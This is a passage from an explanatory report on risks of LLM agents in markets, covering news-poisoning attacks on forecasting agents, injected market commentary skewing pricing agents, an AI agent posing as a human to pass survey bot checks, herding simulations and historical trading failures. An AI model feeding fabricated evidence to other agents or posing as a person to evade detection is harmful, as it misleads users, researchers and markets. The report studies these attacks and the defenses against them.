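| The wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| The right way | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 48% | 52% |

The attackers were guessing, so about half of their articles supported the correct answer. The models' forecasts became as accurate as those guesses, which on these questions were no worse than the models' original forecasts. A manager who tracked only average accuracy would not notice that an outsider was controlling the forecasts.

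Zhang and Stadie also tested whether a model could filter out fabricated passages. Shown one passage at a time, four models flagged 98 percent of the fabricated passages but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. This supports the earlier argument that a filter can't reliably recognize a convincing fabrication from its text alone. The strongest combination of defenses stopped attacks that used up to four articles, but it discarded 39 percent of the genuine news, and sixteen altered copies of a real article still got past it.

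Contradictory evidence didn't make the models more cautious either. They wrote 614 explanations after reading two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. None hedged on the direction, though 83 percent mentioned the conflict.

### The same prices, presented differently

Research agents can also watch competitors' prices and recommend what to charge. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated a market in which language models set the prices of two sellers. They kept demand the same and changed only what one of the models read, by writing prices in another format (such as "147 cents" for "1.47"), listing the sellers in a different order, or adding a sentence about the state of the market.

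The table shows the sellers' average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what they would earn by acting as a monopoly.

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal market data | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Prices written in words | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Lowest price listed first | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| A remark that demand was weakening | −1.88 | −0.41 |

The remark about demand did by far the most damage. Both sellers lost profit, because the other seller responded to the price changes.

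The evidence on format and order is weaker because each result is an average of about five runs. Two sets of runs with the small model Llama-8B, neither under attack, averaged −1.19 and 0.79. That gap is larger than the average effect of changing format or order for that model.

Ordinary code can put prices into a standard format before a model reads them. Commentary is harder to handle. Removing commentary brought GPT-4o's result back up to 0.08, but outside a simulation a remark about weak demand may be true, so a real seller who deleted all such remarks would lose useful information.

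### Survey answers from machines

Consumer research often relies on online surveys, and a research agent that reads the published results usually can't see who answered. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent that Westwood built to take surveys while posing as a person. The agent got past logic puzzles, instruction-following tests, and questions designed to expose machines. Its success rate was 99.8 percent, according to the abstract as quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025).

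This shows that AI can contaminate surveys, but not how often it does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two follow-up articles overstate the case and confuse separate risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that an analysis co-written by Prolific employees found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the analysis rigorous but saw organized human fraud as the broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a similar finding by a researcher named Litman, who traced seemingly automated answers to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for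 money.

False answers matter only if they differ from real ones. The survey company Verasight says they do. In Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), it states that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people, although a company that sells surveys has an interest in the subject. The effect on a result is easy to calculate:

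measured share = (1 − AI share) × people's answer + AI share × AI's answer

Suppose 30 percent of households would buy a product, but AI agents answering a survey say yes 60 percent of the time. If a tenth of the respondents are AI agents, the survey reports 33 percent. In a country of 10 million households, that overestimates demand by 300,000 buyers. A larger survey with the same share of AI agents would not reduce this error.

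Some researchers survey a model instead of people, asking it to answer as, for instance, a retired teacher in Ohio. All the responses then come from AI, so the survey in the example would report 60 percent. A company can test the method by asking a small group of real people the same questions. But even if the answers match for familiar products, they may not match for a new one.

### Taking the first offer

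An agent that recommends purchases may also stop looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, lets AI assistants shop for customers and receive offers from businesses. Every model tested strongly favored the first offer to arrive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time under some conditions. In its least biased test, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. A business's position in the search results had a much smaller effect.

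An assistant that takes the first offer saves time and loses nothing if all the offers are equally good, but it overpays when a faster seller charges more. If one seller offers a repair for $120 after two seconds and another offers the same repair for $100 after ten, the assistant overpays by $20. Sellers would then gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices, much like trading firms that compete over microseconds.

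The software can remove the advantage of arriving first by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them to the model together, in random order. This resembles the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed for exchanges.

### What a human reader adds

Wang and Saxena point out that a person who reads about a chief executive's arrest might hesitate or consult a second source, and that a trading agent removes this check. An agent that only does research leaves the decision to a person. This is an advantage when the decision can wait, but it depends on how carefully that person reads.

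Haque and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one report. Grading a report is more work than deciding whether to trust it, but few readers would spend even a tenth of that time checking one. A hurried reader is more likely to check a few numbers against their sources, and the wrong answer about Point72 would pass that test. People also spread false stories themselves, like the researcher who posted the old United Airlines article.

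Random checks also miss many errors. If five of the 50 numbers in a report are wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only one is wrong, the chance falls to 20 percent, even if the whole recommendation depends on that number. It is better to start with the figures that would change the decision, and to check both the value of each figure and what it refers to.

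When a trading agent buys the research directly, as Robinhood plans to allow, it can place its order before anyone has read the report, so a human reader offers no protection.

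## Many agents reacting to the same signal

The owner of a trading agent takes the loss when it acts on bad research. If thousands of agents act on the same research within a few minutes, their orders also move the price, and people who never used an agent can lose money too.

### Acting alike without acting together

Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 300 shares of a company, and each either sells them all or buys 300 more. If they decide independently and both choices are equally likely, most of the orders cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 9,500 shares (300 × √1,000). If they all run on the same model and read the same bad headline, they may all sell, which puts 300,000 shares on the market. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' decisions raises the typical imbalance to about 95,000 shares.

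Correlated behavior means that agents make similar decisions at similar times because they share a model, instructions or information, even if no agent has any evidence that the others exist.

When agents all sell on the same headline, each gets a worse price than if the others had held. Colluding agents, such as Goldstein's simulated algorithms, instead gain from one another's restraint.

Agents can also spread false beliefs to one another when one agent's output becomes another's input. Wang and Saxena found an example in the code of StockAgent, a research design in which every agent's forum posts go unfiltered into all the other agents' prompts the next day. Blocking the posts would prevent this, but agents could still react alike to a headline they each read independently.

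### How selling can feed on itself

Agents that exchange no messages still affect one another through the price. Many traders sell because a price has fallen. Some have an automatic order to sell at a certain loss, some follow trends, and some have borrowed money and must repay it when their shares lose value. An LLM agent may sell because it has lost money. Each sale lowers the price a little more, which gives others a reason to sell.

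Suppose a group of agents sells 1,000 shares for every 1 percent fall in the price, and it takes sales of 2,000 shares to lower the price by 1 percent. A 1 percent fall then leads to a further fall of 0.5 percent. If g is this ratio,

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g), as long as g is less than 1

Bad news that lowers the price by 2 percent leads to further falls of 1 percent, 0.5 percent and so on, for a total fall of 4 percent. Suppose market makers react by withdrawing half their quotes. Sales of 1,000 shares then lower the price by 1 percent, so g is 1 and each round of selling is as large as the last. The fall continues until the agents run out of shares, new buyers arrive, or trading stops.

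Even when agents behave the same way, a market can absorb a sale easily on one day and collapse under a similar one on another because its liquidity has changed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example predates language models. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), recalled that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled American markets all day. By mid-afternoon, sellers had trouble finding buyers.

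A mutual fund then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program paid no attention to price or time and followed one rule:

contracts to sell = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

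The rule is based on the assumption that high volume means the market can absorb more selling. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and volume rises to 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has appeared.

The timeline combines passages from the CFTC and SEC staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), as reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), with the summary in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

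| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders buy some of the contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:27 | The E-Mini has fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes |
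| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |

High-frequency traders rarely hold positions for long, so after about ten minutes of buying they had to sell. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), their selling raised trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. Over the same period, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings, including the fund, sold 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000 net.

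The fall spread to the stock market through arbitrage, as traders bought the cheap futures and sold the more expensive shares or funds that track the index. Liquidity then dried up in many individual shares. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points within minutes before recovering.

The five-second pause came from stop logic, a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard that is triggered when a chain of automatic sell orders threatens to push the price outside a set range. According to IFM (2011), traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them. The E-Mini was then at its low for the day, and its rebound began at that moment, according to slides from the SEC (2010). Five seconds was apparently long enough for buyers to return and for fast traders to stop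 trading contracts with each other, though a single episode can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. The staff report put the fund's program at the center of its account, although the two commissions expressed no view on the report's findings. Chilton saw no single cause. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Pete Kyle argues that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. He also notes that earlier falls that day had already removed many of the standing offers to buy, and that the fund sold unusually quickly for an order of that size. People also disagree about the role of Sarao's false orders.

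The program's trading record is evidence that it was not the whole cause of the fall. At 2:45 it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it finished within 20 minutes of starting. It therefore sold more contracts in the last seven minutes or so, while prices were recovering, than in the 13 minutes of the fall. The seller used the same rule throughout, but its selling did far more damage when buyers were scarce.

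The fund's program followed volume, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the arbitrageurs corrected price differences. Each rule made sense for its owner, but together the rules drove the price down without anyone needing to cooperate.

### A simulated crash with LLM agents

No comparable crash caused by LLM agents is on record, so the evidence about them comes from simulations. In their September study, Wang and Saxena put up to 800 agents in a simulated market for one hour. It has a single share that is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. "Value traders" buy below $100 and sell above it, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Every second, the price changes by

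net shares bought × price impact + a small random amount

The price impact starts at 0.04 cents per share and rises by a factor of up to five when the market becomes volatile, which simulates the withdrawal of liquidity in 2010. Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time the researchers had measured for TradingAgents. The agents start their cycles at different times.

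In most runs, the agents buy or sell with probabilities that the researchers had measured by showing three language models various market situations, so they don't consult a model during the run. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall if its shares were already worth 3 percent less than it had paid. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought some dips, but sometimes sold after a fall if it was losing money.

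Three kinds of shock hit the market after ten minutes. Their effect without any agents is easy to check. If somebody sells steadily, the price falls until the value traders buy at the same rate:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

| Shock | Shares sold per second | Fall from the formula | Average fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report of an SEC investigation | none by itself | none | 0.1% |
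| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |

The last shock is modeled on the size and speed of the 2010 crash. The formula works because the value traders never panic or run out of money. Halving their demand doubles both price falls.

Adding agents makes all three shocks worse. The researchers count a fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. After the fake headline, DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200, and every run with 300. The other two models had similar rates because all three usually sell everything on such a headline. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes, fell to about $91 when the orders arrived, and recovered within minutes. Someone who borrowed and sold shares before posting the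 headline could have bought them back at a large profit without hacking any of the agents.

Three hundred agents own only 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 that the sell program sold with a price fall of 2.6 percent. They cause a larger fall because they sell within one decision cycle. If 400 agents with 120,000 shares all sell over 240 seconds, the market must absorb 500 shares a second instead of 200, and the formula gives a fall of $6.25 instead of $2.50. The simulated fall was larger still, about 9.6 percent.

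The extra fall occurs because each agent sells all its shares at once, and orders move the price more in a volatile market. A 300-share order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market but by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, so when several orders arrive together, the later ones lower the price more. With 200 agents, no run crashed when the researchers removed the link between volatility and price impact, or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. Neither change helped with 400 agents, whose selling rate was high enough to cause a crash anyway.

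The other two shocks show the feedback loop more directly, because the agents have no headline to react to. The market absorbed the sale of 120,000 shares when there were no agents, but the same sale caused a flash crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94 percent with 300. The 2010-sized fall grew from 9.2 percent to 13.8 percent with 200 agents, 17.3 percent with 400 and 23.7 percent with 800. With 400 agents, owners finished 6.9 percent behind someone who had held the shares. Luna's agents had no effect on either shock, because they ignored the price.

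Faster decisions made things worse. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Time between decisions | Sale over ten minutes | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

Most of the agents' sales reach the market near the end of the outside selling when cycles last four minutes, but while that selling is still going on when they last one minute. The shorter cycles also give value traders less time to buy before the next wave. One owner might gain from a faster agent by selling ahead of the others, but if every owner has one, they all sell into a deeper fall.

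True news can have this effect too. When the share's value fell by 8 percent, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value. Their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if the agents had held.

The results for price shocks depend on only nine answers from each model per market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most cases. But the rate at which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash varied from 0 to 100 percent, so the Gemini result is close to uninformative. The headline result is better supported. When Luna made the decisions live, reading prices that its own agents had moved, 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

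### When agreement makes prices more accurate

Agents that act alike are not always harmful, because if they are all right about a company's value, their combined orders move the share price to that value sooner. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which a share's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. The study gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

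The price stayed closer to the asset's value as the number of LLM agents increased. In markets with only LLM agents, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when it detected a gap, but placing large orders is also the trait most likely to cause trouble when the agent is wrong.

The experiment makes this look easier than it would be in a real market. The software gave every agent an imperfect estimate of the share's value, so an agent only had to compare two numbers. The experiment also compared the agents with random traders rather than with people who study companies. It shows that LLM agents can act on a good estimate, but it does not show that they can produce one.

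Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. An agent should buy when the estimate is $120 and the price is $100, but if it believes the estimate is 25 percent too high, it will value the share at $96 and sell. In markets with only LLM agents, the gap between price and value grew to five to seven times what random traders produced. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward the true value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

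Some of this effect may come from the agents following instructions, because the comments also told them to trade on the lower estimate. Each setting was also run only three times. Still, the result fits the simulated headline crash. In both cases the agents made the same mistake at the same time, and adding more agents can't correct a mistake they all share.

### How alike different models are

If different models made different mistakes, a mixture of them would be safer. Ross and colleagues tested this by asking seven models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each answer that the gap between price and value could explain, then measured how closely the remainders matched. The effect of averaging many models follows from

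variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

where N is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between two models. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays. In this experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about two independent ones.

More capable models resembled one another more, and two models from the same company were not noticeably more alike than two from different companies. If this is right, spreading agents across several AI companies would do less than it seems to keep them from reacting the same way.

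The evidence is suggestive at best. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the usual significance test overstates the certainty. Weaker models also tend to answer more erratically, and random variation lowers a correlation even when two models have similar habits. Some of the remainders may also be sensible reactions to a trend or an analyst's opinion rather than errors.

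Other research also finds strong similarity. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 by the formula above. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models that found about 60 percent agreement on wrong answers.

But how similarly the models react depends on the signal. In Wang and Saxena's tests, all three models sold after a report of an SEC investigation, though they responded quite differently to falling prices. Mixing the three therefore did little to prevent the crash triggered by the headline, which still happened in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents. In the 2010-sized crash, the mixture limited the fall to 12.8 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for DeepSeek alone, largely because a third of the agents behaved like Luna and didn't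 sell.

Giving agents different instructions can also reduce crashes. The researchers added a sentence describing each agent's owner as one of five types, such as a buy-and-hold saver or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this cut the rate of headline crashes to 4 percent, though 400 agents still crashed the market every time. But adding one of the types, a momentum trader who sells when prices fall, made Luna's agents respond to prices for the first time. The sale that 400 of them had previously ignored now caused a flash crash in every run.

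*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of market experiment that economists use to study bubbles. The models' strategies differed less from one another than people's do and relied more on the asset's underlying value, and the models did not produce the large bubbles that human traders create. A market with many such agents might therefore be calmer on most days but still vulnerable to one convincing false report.

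### Warnings from central banks

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, made a similar argument before LLM agents were trading for retail customers. Hall (2024) warned in *Monsters in the deep?* that AI traders could make markets more efficient in good times but "increasingly brittle and highly correlated".

Hall reasoned that money flows to whichever trading program earns the most and away from its rivals, and that once firms agree on the best design, nobody has a reason to pay for a different one. Human traders differ partly because none of them can take in all the information, and he argued that those differences help a market survive a shock. He compared the danger of firms relying on the same design to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998 after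 other firms had copied its kind of trading.

Hall also described programs that study other traders' orders instead of a company's value. Such a program may sell an already cheap share because it expects others to sell. He called the speech a thought experiment, stressed that greater correlation was not guaranteed, and said he was not seeing these risks in markets at the time.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, but this remark relies on the FMSB review described earlier, so it is not separate evidence.

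Breeden told Parliament in April that the Bank of England's simulations would focus on herding that could deepen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project places LLM agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The BIS plans to compare them with rule-based agents, which could show whether language models add a new danger or only repeat the one from 2010.

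Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve has raised the subject repeatedly. In a February 2025 speech, *Artificial intelligence*, he warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as InvestmentNews reported. He also thought that profit-seeking agents might converge on coordinated manipulation, which is closer to collusion than to correlated behavior.

Governor Barr discussed herding again on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he attributed herding to traders' reliance on a few models trained on overlapping data. According to CNA, 87 percent of the contacts in a recent Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading agents, though, because the worries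 CNA's article lists are cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

In a Federal Reserve (2025) speech, Governor Lisa Cook said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability, as the simulations also suggest. All these speeches give reasons to expect a problem, but none provides measurements of one.

### How far the simulations apply today

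The simulated market is much thinner than the market for a large company's shares. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, which the researchers compare to a thinly traded stock. They argue that a deeper market would still crash, but it would take more agents. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. The researchers note that 1,500 is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

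That comparison makes a crash look easier to cause than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held roughly $1,000 in July. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, equal to almost half of all the money in those Robinhood accounts at the time. Even in the thinner market, matching the holdings of 400 simulated agents would take 12,000 average accounts with all their money in the same stock.

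The simulated agents also act closer together in time than real agents would. When the researchers gave each agent its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of headline runs, down from 100 percent, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97 percent. Many real agents act only when their owner asks, or once a day. If 400 agents sold a total of 120,000 shares evenly over a full trading day, they would sell about five shares a second, and the formula gives a price fall of 6 cents.

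Real agents could become more synchronized than this, though. An agent that runs whenever a price drops or a headline appears will act at the same time as others with the same trigger. If many users tell their agents to check the market each morning, those agents could also send many orders just after the open.

Another simplification has the opposite effect. The value traders always know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying however far it falls. In 2010, buyers didn't know whether the fall reflected real news, and many stopped buying. A real market could recover more slowly than the simulated one, or crash with fewer sellers.

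The strongest reason to doubt that LLM agents could cause a market-wide crash is that, for now, they control little money. In mid-2026, Robinhood's agentic accounts held about 0.03 percent of the assets on its platform, and the FMSB review found no such agents trading at large firms. If many agents prefer blue chips, as Nesler's did, most of their money is also in the stocks whose prices are hardest to move.

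A crash in one small stock or crypto token would take far less money. The number of agentic accounts is also growing quickly, and agents that follow the same social-media feed could all buy the same obscure stock. As Goldstein noted, researchers can't see which traders use which algorithms, so they may not learn that many agents hold the same stock until those agents start to sell it.

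## Runaway orders and the controls they led to

A single program can also disrupt a market when no other agent copies it and nobody tries to fool it. In a runaway order flow, a program keeps trading after it has done what its owner wanted, or trades on the wrong input. In 2012 a program at the American broker Knight Capital kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. In 2022 a program at Citigroup in London began executing a sell order thousands of times larger than the trader had intended.

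### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. Its order-routing program SMARS received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

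| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg, a function of the router, but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that counts filled shares to another part of the router and doesn't retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of the router's eight servers and misses the eighth |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
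| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders it should not send |
| About 45 minutes later | Knight stops the orders |

The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order program that began that morning. Knight marked the program's orders by reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new code on the seven updated servers, but it started Power Peg on the eighth.

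Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders when

shares filled = shares ordered

After the change in 2005, the code no longer had the count of filled shares. If a customer ordered 500 shares and the server sent child orders for 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five, but without the count it kept sending them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

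The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and having sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of all trading during that time and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

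The system had sent 97 of the warning emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a common response to trouble after a software update, and it would have helped if the new code had been at fault.

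The SEC argues, probably correctly, that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode, but such a check catches only one kind of mistake. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks opened on a Monday still quoting prices from a weekend test. It responded by changing only that system and adding an item to a checklist. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the excess orders of August 2012 whatever their cause.

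### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two British regulators fined Citigroup for the London error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

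A data fault then hid the mistake. The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields showed the true value, and the trader would have had a reason to look at them if the software had left this field blank when it had no price.

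At 8:56 a.m. a warning box appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Most reported soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. The most useful soft warning covered baskets worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed it showed only that the software couldn't find the basket's value. The trader dismissed the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" on a final box showing a total of about $196 billion.

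| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm rejects orders for closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls in the algorithm suspend orders that have begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that no control suspends | 42 | about $25 billion |

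Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled everything at 9:10. This was less than 1 percent of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm, partly because the trader had chosen a method that spreads orders over the whole day. A program that sold immediately could have done far more damage in the same 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

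The staff responsible for monitoring the orders didn't stop them. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When prices fell, that desk phoned other desks and checked newswires to find out why. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a colleague 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

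The trader found the error at 9:07, on a risk screen that showed a large and growing bet against European shares. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and more than three minutes.

The two fines totalled £61.6 million after a 30 percent discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the Authority's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

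### Where a check sits and who can override it

Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router. These checks found nothing wrong because the 212 customer orders were ordinary and the fault occurred later. A check on orders therefore has to run after the last program that can create or multiply them.

A control also has to be able to block an order. Knight's unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit within about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

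Citigroup's checks were better placed, but the person who made the mistake could dismiss the warnings about it. Traders were used to such warnings. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader who had closed a similar warning box said that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal reviewers noted twice that year that managers didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks.

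The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another hard limit blocked any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume. It would also have cancelled the entire basket, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the algorithm.

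A hard limit has to be high enough to let through the largest genuine order, though, so it misses smaller mistakes. Citigroup set the new London limit at $4 billion, about 70 times what the trader had meant to sell. If the trader had added one extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and the limit would not have blocked it. The order would have triggered the $100 million soft warning, but the same trader would have decided whether to ignore it. Requiring a second person to approve orders between the two limits would close this gap but add some delay.

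People can also override a hard limit by changing it. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, Citigroup relaxed a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5 percent price move, raising the threshold to 15 percent. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, this control suspended only 8 orders. Traders on another Citigroup system didn't know that the bank's policy required approval to change the maximum size of a quote, and they changed it about 985 times in just over a year without approval.

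In May 2021, Citigroup also had a runaway program much like Knight's. Technicians had switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed the same check. A software bug caused this to also disable the router's control against duplicate child orders. When a client's order later triggered the fault, the router sent about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed first, at 2:27 p.m. By the time staff stopped the router at 2:45, it had sent 1,066,493 orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect the problem because a disabled control sends no alerts. Regularly sending each control a test order that it should reject would show whether it still works.

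### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash and before Knight's failure. Knight's failure led to the first penalty under the rule, $12 million (SEC, 2013). The table compares this rule's limits with the other main controls.

| Control | Trigger | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order, or a total that includes it, exceeds a set amount | Orders that are too large, too many or repeated |
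| Testing before release | A firm wants to use a new or changed algorithm | Faulty code |
| Kill function | A person or a monitoring program decides to stop an algorithm | A program that misbehaves within its limits |
| Price band | A trade in one stock would take place too far from its recent price | A sudden jump or collapse in one stock |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | Panic across the market |

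Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when their customers direct their own trading through that access. The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. A sound check counts orders that have not traded yet:

positions + open orders + new order ≤ limit

Suppose an account has a limit of $10,000, holds $6,000 of shares and has unfilled orders to buy another $3,000. A new order for $2,000 would bring the total to $11,000, so the broker blocks it. A check that counted only the shares already held, as Knight's position limits did, would put the total at $8,000 and allow the order.

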